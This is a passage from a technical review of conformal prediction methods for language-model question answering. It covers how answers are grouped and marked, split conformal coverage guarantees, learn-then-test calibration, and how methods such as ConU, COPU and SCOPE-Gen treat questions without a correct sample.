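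Azizi processed the same Qwen3-8B answers with four embedding models to test how much the choice of model matters. The share of TriviaQA questions with a matching answer was 78.0% with the default model, 93.7% with bge-large and 100% with e5-large. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the share rose from 53.6% with the default to 100% with e5-large. The e5-large results are higher because that model fails to separate different answers at a cut-off of 0.7, not because Qwen3-8B's answers improved. The experiment used the same embeddings for grouping and for marking, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from each.

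Splitting equivalent answers into separate candidates makes the set longer and distorts frequencies. For example, in 20 replies a model might answer "BMW" eight times and give the correct answer, Volvo Buses, twelve times, using four different wordings three times each. Correct grouping gives two candidates, with Volvo Buses ahead at 60%. Without grouping there are five, and "BMW" leads with 40% because each wording of the correct answer has only 15%. Hu and colleagues score each candidate by one minus the frequency of its cluster, so the correct answer would get a nonconformity score of 0.85 instead of 0.40 and be much more likely to miss the threshold.

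Grouping affects a truth probe's scores even though the probe doesn't use frequencies. The probe scores a particular text, so someone has to choose which wording represents the cluster. If "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" formed one cluster and the most frequent reply represented it, the cluster would get the probe's score for "Volvo", 0.080. Using the highest score in the cluster would give 0.465, but only if somebody had added "Volvo Buses" by hand.

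After building the prediction set, Li and colleagues also remove near-duplicates by merging replies with a similarity above 0.9. This consistently made the sets smaller. The high cut-off matters because merging a correct answer into a wrong one at this stage could undo the coverage that calibration secured.

### Deciding what counts as correct

The simplest marking rule accepts an answer only if it matches the reference text, ignoring differences such as capitalization, so it rejects correct answers that are worded differently, such as "Volvo's bus division". A looser rule accepts any reply that contains the reference. If the reference is "Amsterdam", this rule correctly accepts "It is in Amsterdam" but also accepts "It is in Antwerp, not Amsterdam".

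Another approach is to accept an answer if its similarity to the reference exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues use 0.6 by default, but they also tried other thresholds on 8,000 TriviaQA questions with LLaMA-3.1-8B. They repeated the test with an entailment rule, which accepts an answer if it entails the reference or the reference entails it, provided neither contradicts the other. The table gives the share of questions with no admissible answer among the samples.

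| Marking rule | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5 | 1.07% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| Similarity above 0.6 | 4.86% | 3.40% | 2.35% |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 13.49% | 10.06% | 7.57% |
| Entailment | 17.79% | 13.81% | 10.73% |

With 20 samples, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increases measured sampling failure 17-fold, from 0.44% to 7.57%. Taking more samples has a much smaller effect, as going from 5 to 20 at a threshold of 0.6 only halves the failure rate. The measured failure rate is even higher with 20 samples at a threshold of 0.7 than with 5 at 0.5.

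Any coverage figure therefore depends on its marking rule. A user who accepts a failure rate of 5% could apparently get it from these 20 samples with a threshold of 0.6, but not with 0.7. The table doesn't show which threshold is right. That would require comparing each rule's marks with marks people gave the same answers.

### How often model judges are wrong

Gekhman and colleagues made such a comparison for a model judge. Their judge was Qwen2.5-14B, which is larger than the models whose answers it marked and comes from a different family. Simple prompts didn't work well enough, so they wrote a short decision procedure for each type of question. For questions about marriage, the judge first checks that both answers refer to a person, then decides whether they refer to the same person. If it decides they differ, it checks that verdict. The judge only marks answers that fail an exact text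 match.

The researchers marked 1,080 of these answers by hand, half that the judge had accepted and half that it had rejected. They weighted the results to reflect how common each kind of answer was. Exact matching found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. The judge apparently found all of them, and between 91% (for manufacturers) and 100% (for record labels) of the answers it accepted were correct.

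Accuracy would not have shown this difference, because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1. A rule that rejected every answer would be right 98% of the time, and exact matching reached at least 98% accuracy while missing most of the correct answers.

The figure of 100% for correct answers found is uncertain because it rests on a small check. Gekhman and colleagues found no mistakes among the 540 rejected answers they checked, but on the marriage questions alone the judge rejected about 311,000 answers and accepted about 3,400. If it wrongly rejected one answer in 500, a check of 540 would still find no mistakes about a third of the time. At that rate, the judge would have missed around 620 correct answers about marriages, or 15% of the total. The researchers acknowledge that the true figure is probably slightly below 100%.

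Wrongly accepted answers are a bigger problem for coverage, because one is enough to make a question count as covered, and they accumulate as the pool grows. If a judge accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 100 different wrong answers about 10% of the time. Some of the apparent benefit of sampling more may therefore come from judging errors.

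Two judges can also agree on most questions but disagree on which answers count as matches. Azizi marked answers with a series of text and similarity tests, then gave the 4,118 questions without a match to two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite found a match for 168 of them, but Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on only 73 of those. Their overall agreement was still 97.4%, mainly because most questions clearly had no match. The check covered only questions without a match under the tests, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the tests had accepted.

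### Aliases, levels of detail and several correct answers

Reference answers cause errors too. Many datasets list aliases (other names for the same answer), and a bad alias can make a marking rule accept any reply. One alias in PopQA is just a flag emoji. Azizi's text test strips such symbols before comparing, which leaves an empty string, and every reply contains an empty string. The error affected only six of 10,520 labels, but nobody would notice it from the coverage figures.

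Answers can also differ in how specific they are. In the Volvo example, the reference is "Volvo Buses", but the judge also accepted "Volvo". That seems reasonable if the question is which company makes the bus, but too lenient if it is which division does. Gekhman and colleagues mostly avoided this problem through their choice of relations. Only five of the 24 they considered met their criteria, and they used four of those. Their judge may therefore make more errors than they measured on questions such as where someone was educated or who owns a company.

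Some questions have several correct answers. Azizi gives the example of South Africa, which has three capitals, one for each branch of government. If the reference lists only Pretoria, a set containing only Cape Town and Bloemfontein counts as a failure, and a probe that ranks them highly seems wrong. If the reference lists all three, a set containing only Pretoria counts as covered, because coverage requires just one admissible answer. A user who needs all the correct answers would have to calibrate for a different target.

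The grouping and marking rules also need to be settled before researchers calibrate the threshold. Azizi notes that researchers can tune these rules on separate data, but that tuning them on the calibration or test questions invalidates the coverage guarantee. Even on separate data, choosing the rule that finds the most matches would be a mistake, because it would favour an embedding model like e5-large, which found a match for every question.

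## Split conformal prediction and what it guarantees

After fixing the rules for grouping and marking answers, the researcher still has to choose the threshold. Split conformal prediction uses a calibration set to choose it in a way that guarantees coverage. The method is easiest to follow on multiple-choice questions, because the correct answer is always one of the options and so always has a score.

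### Choosing the threshold

The method needs a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly an answer fits a question, so lower is better. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to an option. With a truth probe, it could be one minus the probe's output. The procedure, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates present it in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), has four steps:

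1. Fix the score function, using only data that is separate from the calibration questions.
2. Score the correct answer to each of the n calibration questions. The wrong options play no part here.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the target risk, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, score every option and keep those at or below the threshold.

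With 99 calibration questions and a target risk of 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The prediction set then contains every option that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If a model asked for the capital of Uganda gives Kampala 0.70, Buenos Aires 0.16, Thimphu 0.10 and Bandar Seri Begawan 0.04, the set contains Kampala and Buenos Aires.

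### Why the guarantee holds

The proof compares the test question with the calibration questions. The correct answer to the test question also has a score, although the user doesn't know which option is correct. With the 99 calibration scores, there are 100 scores of correct answers. We assume for now that no two are equal.

The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score, the test score, is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. In that case, at most 89 calibration scores are lower, so the test score is among the 90 lowest of the 100 calibration and test scores combined. Otherwise, at least 90 calibration scores are lower, so the test score is not among the 90 lowest.

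This is where the proof uses exchangeability. Because the order of the questions makes no difference, the test score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The probability that it is among the 90 lowest is therefore 90/100. For any n and α, the same argument gives

P(the set contains the correct answer) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The inequality holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and the rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage. Ties can only increase coverage, since an option that ties with the threshold stays in the set.

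The formula also shows why the rule uses n + 1. With 100 calibration questions and a target risk of 0.1, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the rule takes the 91st. If k is larger than n, no calibration score is high enough and the set has to include every option. At the same target risk, this happens with eight or fewer calibration questions.

The ranks are equally likely only if the score function treats calibration and test questions alike. A probe trained on the calibration questions would tend to score their correct answers better than correct answers to new questions, which would make the threshold too strict. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that even choosing between two finished models by their error on the calibration data breaks the guarantee. Choosing a probe's layer that way would also break it. Exchangeability can also fail because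 the model itself changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found coverage as low as 69%, against a target of 90%, when a model's settings differed between calibration and use.

### A poor score still gives valid sets

The coverage guarantee holds even if the score is bad at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a researcher ignores the model and gives each option a random score between 0 and 1. The threshold will be close to 0.9, so every option, right or wrong, has about a 90% chance of entering the set. Coverage is 90%, but the average set contains 3.6 of the four options. If every option gets the same score, they all tie with the threshold and the set always contains all four. A probe trained with the labels reversed would also produce valid sets, although they would usually be larger than the sets from random scores.

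Evidence that a score separates right answers from wrong ones therefore has to come from the size of the sets, not from reaching the target coverage. Random scores need a share 1 − α of the options to reach a coverage of 1 − α, and a useful score needs a smaller share.

Two reasonable scores can also produce sets of different sizes at the same coverage. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared several scores on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At 95% coverage, one minus the option's probability gave sets of 2.43 options on average, while a more elaborate score, based on adding up the probabilities of the top-ranked options, gave sets of 2.60.

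*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2019) argues that the order in which a score ranks the examples matters, not its exact values. Halving every output of a probe would also halve the threshold, so the sets would stay the same. The probe's highest score on the Volvo question was 0.465, which is therefore not a problem in itself.

But this order runs across questions, whereas K, the share of correctly ordered pairs, compares only candidates for the same question. Suppose that on half the questions a probe's output is 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.5 for every wrong answer, while on the other half it is 0.4 for the correct answer and 0.1 for every wrong answer. K is 1 on every question. To cover 90% of questions, however, the threshold must be at most 0.4, so the answer sets for the first half include every wrong answer.

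### Coverage for a particular question

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over questions, so a method can meet it while failing on a whole group. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a method with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and no women. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose forecasts are right 95% of the time overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. If 90% of the questions are about capitals and the rest are about buses, a method could meet a 90% target by covering every question about capitals and none about buses.

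This also happens with language models. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) studied a conformal filter that removes doubtful claims from a model's text. The filtered text was substantially more likely to contain errors on subjects that the model's training data probably covered poorly.

Conditional coverage is a stronger requirement. The set must contain the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α for each question. Vovk, adapting a result by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of questions and answers. If a question has zero probability of appearing in the calibration set, a method with this guarantee would have to include each option, right or wrong, with probability at least 1 − α. With four options and α = 0.1, the set would contain at least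 3.6 options on average, which is no better than random scores would give.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by altering the distribution slightly. For any question and any option, they consider a distribution identical to the real one, except that this question occasionally comes up and that option is always its correct answer. A method that guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution must include the option at least 90% of the time. But if the question is rare enough, it almost never appears among the calibration questions, so the method cannot distinguish the two distributions and must include the option about as often under the real one. The same argument applies to every other option.

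Strictly, a written question has some nonzero probability p. With n calibration questions, the same argument shows that each option must enter the set with probability at least 1 − α − np. For a one-in-a-million question and 1,000 calibration questions, this lowers the bound by only 0.001.

Barber and colleagues examined a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. Raising marginal coverage to 99.5% meets it, because even if all the failures fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of it. But this makes the predictions much less precise. Barber and colleagues proved, for numerical predictions such as a change in blood pressure, that essentially no method can do better. The requirement is hard to meet because it covers every conceivable subgroup, including ones nobody would think to check.

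Group-wise calibration is a partial remedy that works for groups chosen in advance. For example, the researcher can sort the questions by topic and compute a separate threshold from each topic's calibration questions. The rank argument then applies within each topic, so coverage is at least 1 − α for every topic. Cherian and colleagues use a more general method that also allows overlapping groups, such as groups defined by medical field and by question source.

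Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, applied group-wise calibration to next-word prediction, where the options are the model's whole vocabulary. They sorted predictions into ten groups by entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the words. The model was overconfident in every group, and most overconfident where entropy was lowest, so the groups needed different thresholds.

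Calibrating each group separately requires a larger calibration set, because each group needs enough questions of its own. At a target risk of 0.1, a group with eight or fewer calibration questions must have answer sets that include every option. Coverage can still vary within a group. For example, a threshold for questions about manufacturers may cover the correct answers for nearly all the cars but few of the buses.

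The marginal guarantee limits how widespread poor coverage can be. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives such limits using standard inequalities. For example, if the average failure rate is at most 10%, no more than a fifth of questions can have a failure rate of 50% or higher, because that fifth alone would account for the full 10%. These limits don't identify which questions have poor coverage.

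### An unlucky calibration set

The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as test questions. Once a researcher has drawn 99 calibration questions and set the threshold, the share of future questions that the method covers is fixed, and may be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, if the questions are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie, this share varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

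With 99 calibration questions and a target risk of 0.1, coverage averages 90% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage is below 90% for 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. With 999 calibration questions, the standard deviation falls to just under one point.

A user who will calibrate only once may want protection against a calibration set that happens to give low coverage. They can choose a second number, δ, and require coverage of at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that this is often called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee.

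Vovk showed that split conformal prediction can guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α for a particular calibration set, with probability at least 1 − δ, by using a higher threshold, which keeps more options. For 99 calibration questions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Vovk's binomial formula sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. Average coverage rises to 95%, and the chance that coverage is below 90% falls from 46% to 2.5%. With these values of α and δ, this guarantee needs at least 29 calibration questions, while the guarantee on average needs nine. The proof also requires independent draws, so exchangeability is no longer enough.

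The PAC guarantee still averages over test questions. It makes low overall coverage unlikely, but the method could miss the correct answer to every question about buses.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, ran an early test with LLaMA-13B on 16 MMLU subjects. They scored each option as one minus its probability, calibrated on half of each subject's questions, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Coverage reached the 90% target in every subject. The average set size ranged from 2.4 options in marketing to 3.7 in formal logic.

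The formal logic sets contained about 3.6 options, as many as random scores would give. At a target of 80%, they contained 3.2, again the same as for random scores. So although the sets were valid, the model's probabilities barely helped exclude wrong answers in formal logic.

*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models or model families on five tasks with six options per question. The lowest coverage for any model and task was 89.56%, against a target of 90%. With 5,000 calibration and 5,000 test questions per task, chance alone can easily produce a shortfall this large.

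A later study shows how much set size can vary at the same coverage. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Arabic-focused model Jais-adapted-7B-chat on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, target and type of probability. The table gives the results for the 90% target.

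| Model and language | Accuracy | Coverage | Average share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 90.5% | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 90.1% | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 90.2% | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 90.0% | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

Sets built from random scores would need to include 90% of the options to reach 90% coverage, so the Arabic sets from Jais exclude barely more options than random sets would. The two exams differ in subject and level, so Mariya doesn't attribute the differences between languages to language itself.

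The models' probabilities were also badly overconfident. Qwen gave more than 99% probability to its chosen option on 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those answers were correct. Mariya corrected this with temperature scaling, which applies a single fitted temperature to the option probabilities. This removed 82% to 93% of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the average size of Qwen's English sets stayed at 2.51 options.

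## Prediction sets built from a model's samples

For open questions, researchers have to build the prediction set from the model's samples, so a correct answer has a score only if the model produces it. This is also true of the calibration questions. If a model answers "BMW" to the Volvo question in all 20 samples, that question has no correct sample whose score could help set the threshold.

Researchers can count such a question as a failure, leave it out, or add the correct answer themselves. Their choice changes what a coverage figure of 90% means.

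### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set one draw at a time, using three thresholds:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Reject the answer if its quality score is below the first threshold, or if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above the second. Otherwise, add it to the set.
3. Compute a confidence score for the whole set. Stop if it reaches the third threshold, and otherwise return to step 1, up to a limit of 20 draws.

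The quality score is the model's probability for the answer, adjusted for length. The similarity score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of their wording two texts share in the same order. Three measures of the set's confidence were tried: the number of draws so far, the highest quality score in the set, and the sum of the quality scores.

Suppose the quality threshold is 0.05 and sampling stops when the qualities of the answers in the set sum to at least 0.8. The first draw is "BMW", with a quality of 0.60, and it enters the set. The second is "BMW" again, so it is left out as a duplicate. The third is "Stellantis", which is left out because its quality of 0.02 is below the threshold. The fourth is "Volvo", with a quality of 0.25, which enters the set, brings the sum to 0.85 and ends the sampling with two answers. If the rule used the highest quality instead of the sum, sampling would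 continue because 0.60 is below 0.8.

These are all external scores, but as in split conformal prediction, the guarantee holds for any scores that the researcher fixes in advance.

### Choosing the thresholds with learn-then-test

Split conformal prediction sorts one list of scores and picks one of them as the threshold, so it can't set three interacting thresholds at once. Quach and colleagues instead use learn-then-test, a framework that Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2021. It tests each combination of thresholds as a separate hypothesis.

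For each combination, the researcher builds a set for every calibration question and counts how many sets contain no admissible answer. The null hypothesis is that the combination's true failure rate is above the target risk α. With n calibration questions, the p-value is

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ number of failures)

which is the probability of seeing so few failures if the true rate were exactly α. A small p-value is evidence that the combination meets the target. With 100 calibration questions and a target risk of 0.3, 22 failures give a p-value of 0.048, while 23 give 0.076. If the researcher accepts a 5% chance of error, the first combination passes and the second doesn't.

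Testing many combinations makes lucky passes likely. Ten possible values for each threshold give 1,000 combinations. If all of them had a true failure rate just above 30%, about 48 would pass on average. A researcher who then picked the one with the smallest sets would be using an invalid combination. Learn-then-test therefore limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of approving even one invalid combination. The simplest way is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. But then a combination would pass only if it failed on at most 12 of the 100 questions, and many valid combinations would not pass.

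Quach and colleagues use a less wasteful method. They set aside part of the calibration data and use it to discard any combination that another one beats on both coverage and efficiency. They order the rest from most to least likely to meet the target, then test them in that order on the remaining data, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first one that fails. They don't need to correct for multiple tests, because the procedure can approve an invalid combination only if it approves the earliest invalid one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

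If several combinations pass, the researchers choose the one that minimizes the average of the set's size and the share of draws made after the first correct answer. Unlike in split conformal prediction, they can reuse the calibration data for this choice, because the guarantee covers all the passing combinations at once.

The result is a PAC guarantee, in which δ is the accepted chance of error, 5% here. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) shows that coverage averaged over calibration sets is then at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), or 85.5% when α = 0.1. The proof requires questions drawn independently from one distribution, so it doesn't apply to successive turns of a conversation.

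The method keeps every calibration question. If the 20 draws contain no correct answer, the question counts as a failure under every combination of thresholds. If there are too many such questions, no combination passes and the method returns no sets.

The guarantee also holds when the marking rule is too strict. If the researcher calibrates with exact matching, coverage will be at least as high under a more generous rule that also accepts "Volvo's bus division". But if the judge accepts wrong answers during calibration, real coverage can fall short of the guarantee.

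### Trivia, news summaries and X-ray reports

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. LLaMA-13B answered TriviaQA questions, and an answer was admissible if it matched a reference exactly, ignoring case, articles and punctuation. A second model summarised news articles, and a summary was admissible if it scored at least 0.35 on ROUGE-L against a human one. A third model wrote reports on chest X-rays, and a report was admissible if an automatic classifier gave it and the radiologist's report the same labels for 14 conditions.

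They repeated each experiment 100 times, using 30% of the data for calibration and the rest for testing. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, stopping by the sum or the maximum of the quality scores produced sets that, averaged over the targets they tested, were less than half the size of those produced by stopping after a fixed number of draws.

Kladny and colleagues later ran the method on the same tasks with a target risk of 0.3 and only 600 calibration examples, using LLaMA-2-7B for the trivia questions. On average, the sets contained 2.0 trivia answers, 6.7 news summaries or 14.4 X-ray reports. For the X-ray reports, no combination of thresholds passed in 24% of the runs. A doctor would have to read about 14 reports to have a 70% chance of seeing an acceptable one, so the guarantee has little practical use there.

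In one news example, the result depended heavily on the marking rule, which measures shared wording. The article was about a piece of a boat found off Oregon. Draw 16 reported that the boat might come from the 2011 tsunami in Japan and that biologists considered the environmental threat small, but it was marked inadmissible. Draw 19 gave the same two facts in slightly different words and was the first summary marked admissible. Before draw 19, the procedure had rejected 11 summaries as too similar to earlier ones and kept seven inadmissible ones.

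### Scoring answers by agreement

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, draw a fixed number of answers and score each by how well it agrees with the others. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. After grouping the answers into K semantic clusters, they compute the nonconformity score of an answer y as

U(y) = 1 − ½F(y) − ½ · (1/K) · Σ S(y, yₖ)F(yₖ)

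F is the share of samples in an answer's cluster, S is the similarity between two answers, and the sum runs over all K clusters. An answer gets a low score if it is frequent or resembles other frequent answers.

For example, suppose a model answers "BMW" seven times and "Volvo" three times, and the similarity between the two is 0.3. "BMW" gets a score of 0.45 and "Volvo" 0.72, so "BMW", with the lower score, enters the set first. A score like this can't recover a fact that the model encodes but rarely states, because answers that appear less often get worse scores.

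For each calibration question, the method takes the score of the correct sample most similar to the reference answer. It then uses these scores to set the threshold by the usual split conformal rule. This requires at least one correct sample for every calibration question, and the proof assumes the same for every test question.

In tests with seven models, four datasets and ten samples per question, coverage was at least 90% in all 28 combinations at a target risk of 0.1. The average set size ranged from 1.03 to 4.28 answers. At a target risk of 0.01, coverage was above 99% in all combinations.

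These last figures are surprisingly high. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's most likely answer was correct on only 38% of questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, yet its prediction sets had 100% coverage. For that to happen, the ten samples must have included an admissible answer for every question tested. Either the marking rule was lenient, or the test also left out questions without a correct sample.

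An appendix to *ConU* defends the assumption that the samples for a test question include a correct answer. It argues that if all N calibration questions have a correct sample, then by exchangeability a test question lacks one with probability at most 1/(N + 1). But the method keeps only calibration questions that have a correct sample. New questions haven't been filtered this way, so they are not exchangeable with the calibration questions. *ConU* acknowledges that real applications would need a way to check whether the samples include a correct answer.

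### What happens when failed questions are left out

Suppose a researcher has 999 calibration questions and a target risk of 0.1, and the samples contain no correct answer for 50 of the questions. The researcher can keep those 50 and give each an infinite nonconformity score. The threshold is then the 900th smallest of the 999 scores. About 95% of all questions have a correct answer among their samples, and the threshold admits that answer for about 95% of them (900 of the 949 with finite scores). Overall coverage is therefore about 90%, which matches the target risk of 0.1.

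The other option is to discard the 50 questions. This gives a stricter threshold, the 855th smallest of the remaining 949 scores. It covers 90% of the questions that have a correct sample, but only about 85.5% of all questions. The table also shows the results when 300 questions lack a correct sample, assuming that new questions fail at the same rate.

| Questions without a correct sample | Treatment | Threshold | Coverage when a correct sample exists | Coverage of all questions |
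|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 999 | Keep, with infinite scores | 900th score | about 95% | about 90% |
| 50 of 999 | Discard | 855th score | 90% | about 85.5% |
| 300 of 999 | Keep, with infinite scores | infinite | no finite set | no finite set |
| 300 of 999 | Discard | 630th score | 90% | about 63% |

The mathematics still holds after discarding, but the claim changes from "the set contains a correct answer for 90% of questions" to "the set contains a correct answer for 90% of the questions for which the model produced one". A user can't act on the second claim without knowing whether the model produced a correct answer to their question. In the last row, a user who relies on the 90% figure would get a set with no correct answer 37% of the time instead of the expected 10%.

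If we keep the failures, the third row shows that the samples can't support a 90% guarantee. Discarding the failures hides this and makes a weak model look as reliable as a strong one.

### Predicting how many draws a question needs

In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) keep the failed questions but avoid infinite scores. Their method, Generative Prediction Sets, calibrates the number of draws and does not score the answers.

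For each calibration question, they record K, the number of draws up to and including the first correct answer. The budget is 25 draws, and if none is correct, K is set to 26. They also train a predictor on separate questions to estimate f, the chance that a single draw is correct. If this estimate were exact, the number of draws needed to see a correct answer with probability 1 − α would be

q = ⌈ln α / ln(1 − f)⌉

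Since the estimate isn't exact, they give each calibration question a score of K − q, or zero if that is negative. Split conformal prediction turns these scores into a correction, which they add to q for every new question.

Suppose the target risk is 0.1 and the correction is three draws. If a question's estimated f is 0.2, q is 11, so the set contains the distinct answers from 14 draws. If the estimate is 0.1, q is 22, and the total of 25 draws uses the whole budget. If it is 0.05, the total is 48 draws, which exceeds the budget, so the method abstains.

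This is why the failed questions matter less here. A calibration question with no correct sample scores zero if the predictor already put q at 26 or more, so only unexpected failures increase the correction. With a good predictor, the method can abstain on hard questions and still return sets for the others, whereas Conformal Language Modeling either approves a combination of thresholds for all questions or returns nothing.

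On MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o mini found a correct answer within 25 samples about 85% of the time. Shahrokhi and colleagues report that Conformal Language Modeling returned no sets at target risks below 0.2 and succeeded in every run only when the target was raised to 0.25. At a target risk of about 0.1, the best version of their own method returned a finite set containing a correct answer for at least 45% of questions on TriviaQA and two mathematics datasets. The method did less well on a programming dataset, where the predictor had only 150 training examples.

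An abstention counts as a success under the coverage guarantee, because abstaining formally means returning the set of all possible answers. With a target error rate of 0.1, a method could therefore abstain on 50% of the questions, return sets with no correct answer on 10% and return sets with a correct answer on the remaining 40%. Users need to see the abstention rate next to the coverage.

The best predictor uses hidden states only for the question, so it can't distinguish the answer "BMW" from "Volvo Buses". GPT-4o mini's hidden states aren't public, so the researchers used those of Phi-2, a much smaller model. The good results are therefore evidence that a question's difficulty can be predicted from the question itself, as Ashuach and colleagues also found, but they aren't evidence of what GPT-4o mini encodes.

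### Adding the reference answer

*COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) samples a few answers to each question, usually five, removes duplicates and adds the reference answer if the model didn't produce it. It then computes each candidate's answer probability, converts these probabilities into shares that add up to 1, and uses one minus an answer's share as its nonconformity score. Because the reference answer is always among the candidates, every calibration question has a finite score and none has to be discarded.

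They also add the reference answer to the candidates for the test questions. They therefore report coverage for sets that nobody could build without already knowing the answer. Across six models and four datasets, this coverage ranged from 87% to 97% at a target of 90%. At a target of 75% on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, their sets contained 1.47 answers on average, against 2.26 for Conformal Language Modeling, but the comparison is unfair because only Conformal Language Modeling had to find the correct answer by sampling.

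*COPU* doesn't give users a set they can rely on, but it is still useful as a measurement. Like the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, it tests how a score treats a correct answer that the model may never have produced.

A user could add reference answers to the candidates for calibration questions but not for new ones. The correct answer to a new question would then have about a 90% chance of scoring well enough to enter the set, but it could enter only if the model sampled it. If the samples lack a correct answer for 20% of questions, coverage would be between 70% and 80%. It would be 70% if the model sampled all of the correct answers that score badly, and 80% if it sampled none of them.

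### Calibrating in stages

SCOPE-Gen, by Kladny and colleagues, calibrates sampling and filtering separately. The first stage draws answers until a threshold is reached, the second removes near-duplicates, and the third removes low-quality answers. Each stage has its own share of the calibration questions and its own risk level. If every stage keeps a correct answer with probability 96.55%, given that the previous one did, overall coverage is 0.9655³, or about 90%. If the first stage draws no correct answer for a calibration question, that question gets an infinite score. Calibration of the filters leaves out questions whose set no longer contains a correct answer, which is valid because the earlier stages already account for those failures.

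The staged design also reduces marking, since checkers can stop at the first correct answer to each calibration question. For the X-ray reports, this cut the checks per example from 20 to 4.2. The sets also averaged 7.4 reports instead of 14.4, though calibration still failed in 20% of the runs.

*Sample then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRON, a two-stage method for models that also process images or video. The first stage calibrates how many answers to sample. The second calibrates which answers to keep, scoring them by how often they recur. Each stage has its own risk level, and the two levels together limit the overall failure rate.

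The table compares the five methods whose treatment of failed questions is described above.

| Method | What it samples | What it scores | What it guarantees | Calibration questions without a correct sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Language Modeling | Up to 20 answers, until the set is good enough | Each answer, and the set as a whole | Coverage of all questions, for most calibration sets | Kept as failures |
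| ConU | A fixed number of answers | Agreement with the other samples | Average coverage of questions that have a correct sample | Discarded |
| Generative Prediction Sets | A number predicted from the question | The number of draws | Average coverage of all questions, with abstentions counted as covered | Kept, with K one above the budget |
| COPU | A fixed number of answers, plus the reference | Token probabilities | Average coverage if the candidates include the reference | Kept, with the reference added |
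| SCOPE-Gen | Answers until a threshold is reached | The sampled set, then similarity and quality | Average coverage of all questions | Kept for sampling, discarded for filtering |

### Methods for tokens and for long answers

Two other uses of conformal prediction in text generation have similar names but different guarantees. Conformal nucleus sampling, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, controls which tokens a model may choose next. Its guarantee covers only that choice, so a model can choose a plausible token at every step and still name the wrong company. Methods like that of Cherian and colleagues start from one long response and remove doubtful claims until, with high probability, everything left is correct. Quach and colleagues offer a version of this for individual sentences. Removing more text makes this guarantee easier to meet, and an empty response always meets it, whereas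 a prediction set needs only one correct answer, so adding answers helps. Claim removal also requires a response with several separate claims, as Kladny and colleagues point out, so it doesn't suit a question whose answer is just the name of a bus maker.

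## The limit on coverage when no sample is correct

A prediction set made only of sampled answers can't contain an answer the model didn't sample. If 20% of questions have no admissible answer among their samples, coverage can't exceed 80%, however good the score or lenient the threshold. This maximum is the coverage ceiling, the share of questions with at least one admissible sampled answer.

### Why no filter can exceed the ceiling

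A filter can only remove candidates. Every covered question is therefore one whose samples already included an admissible answer, which gives

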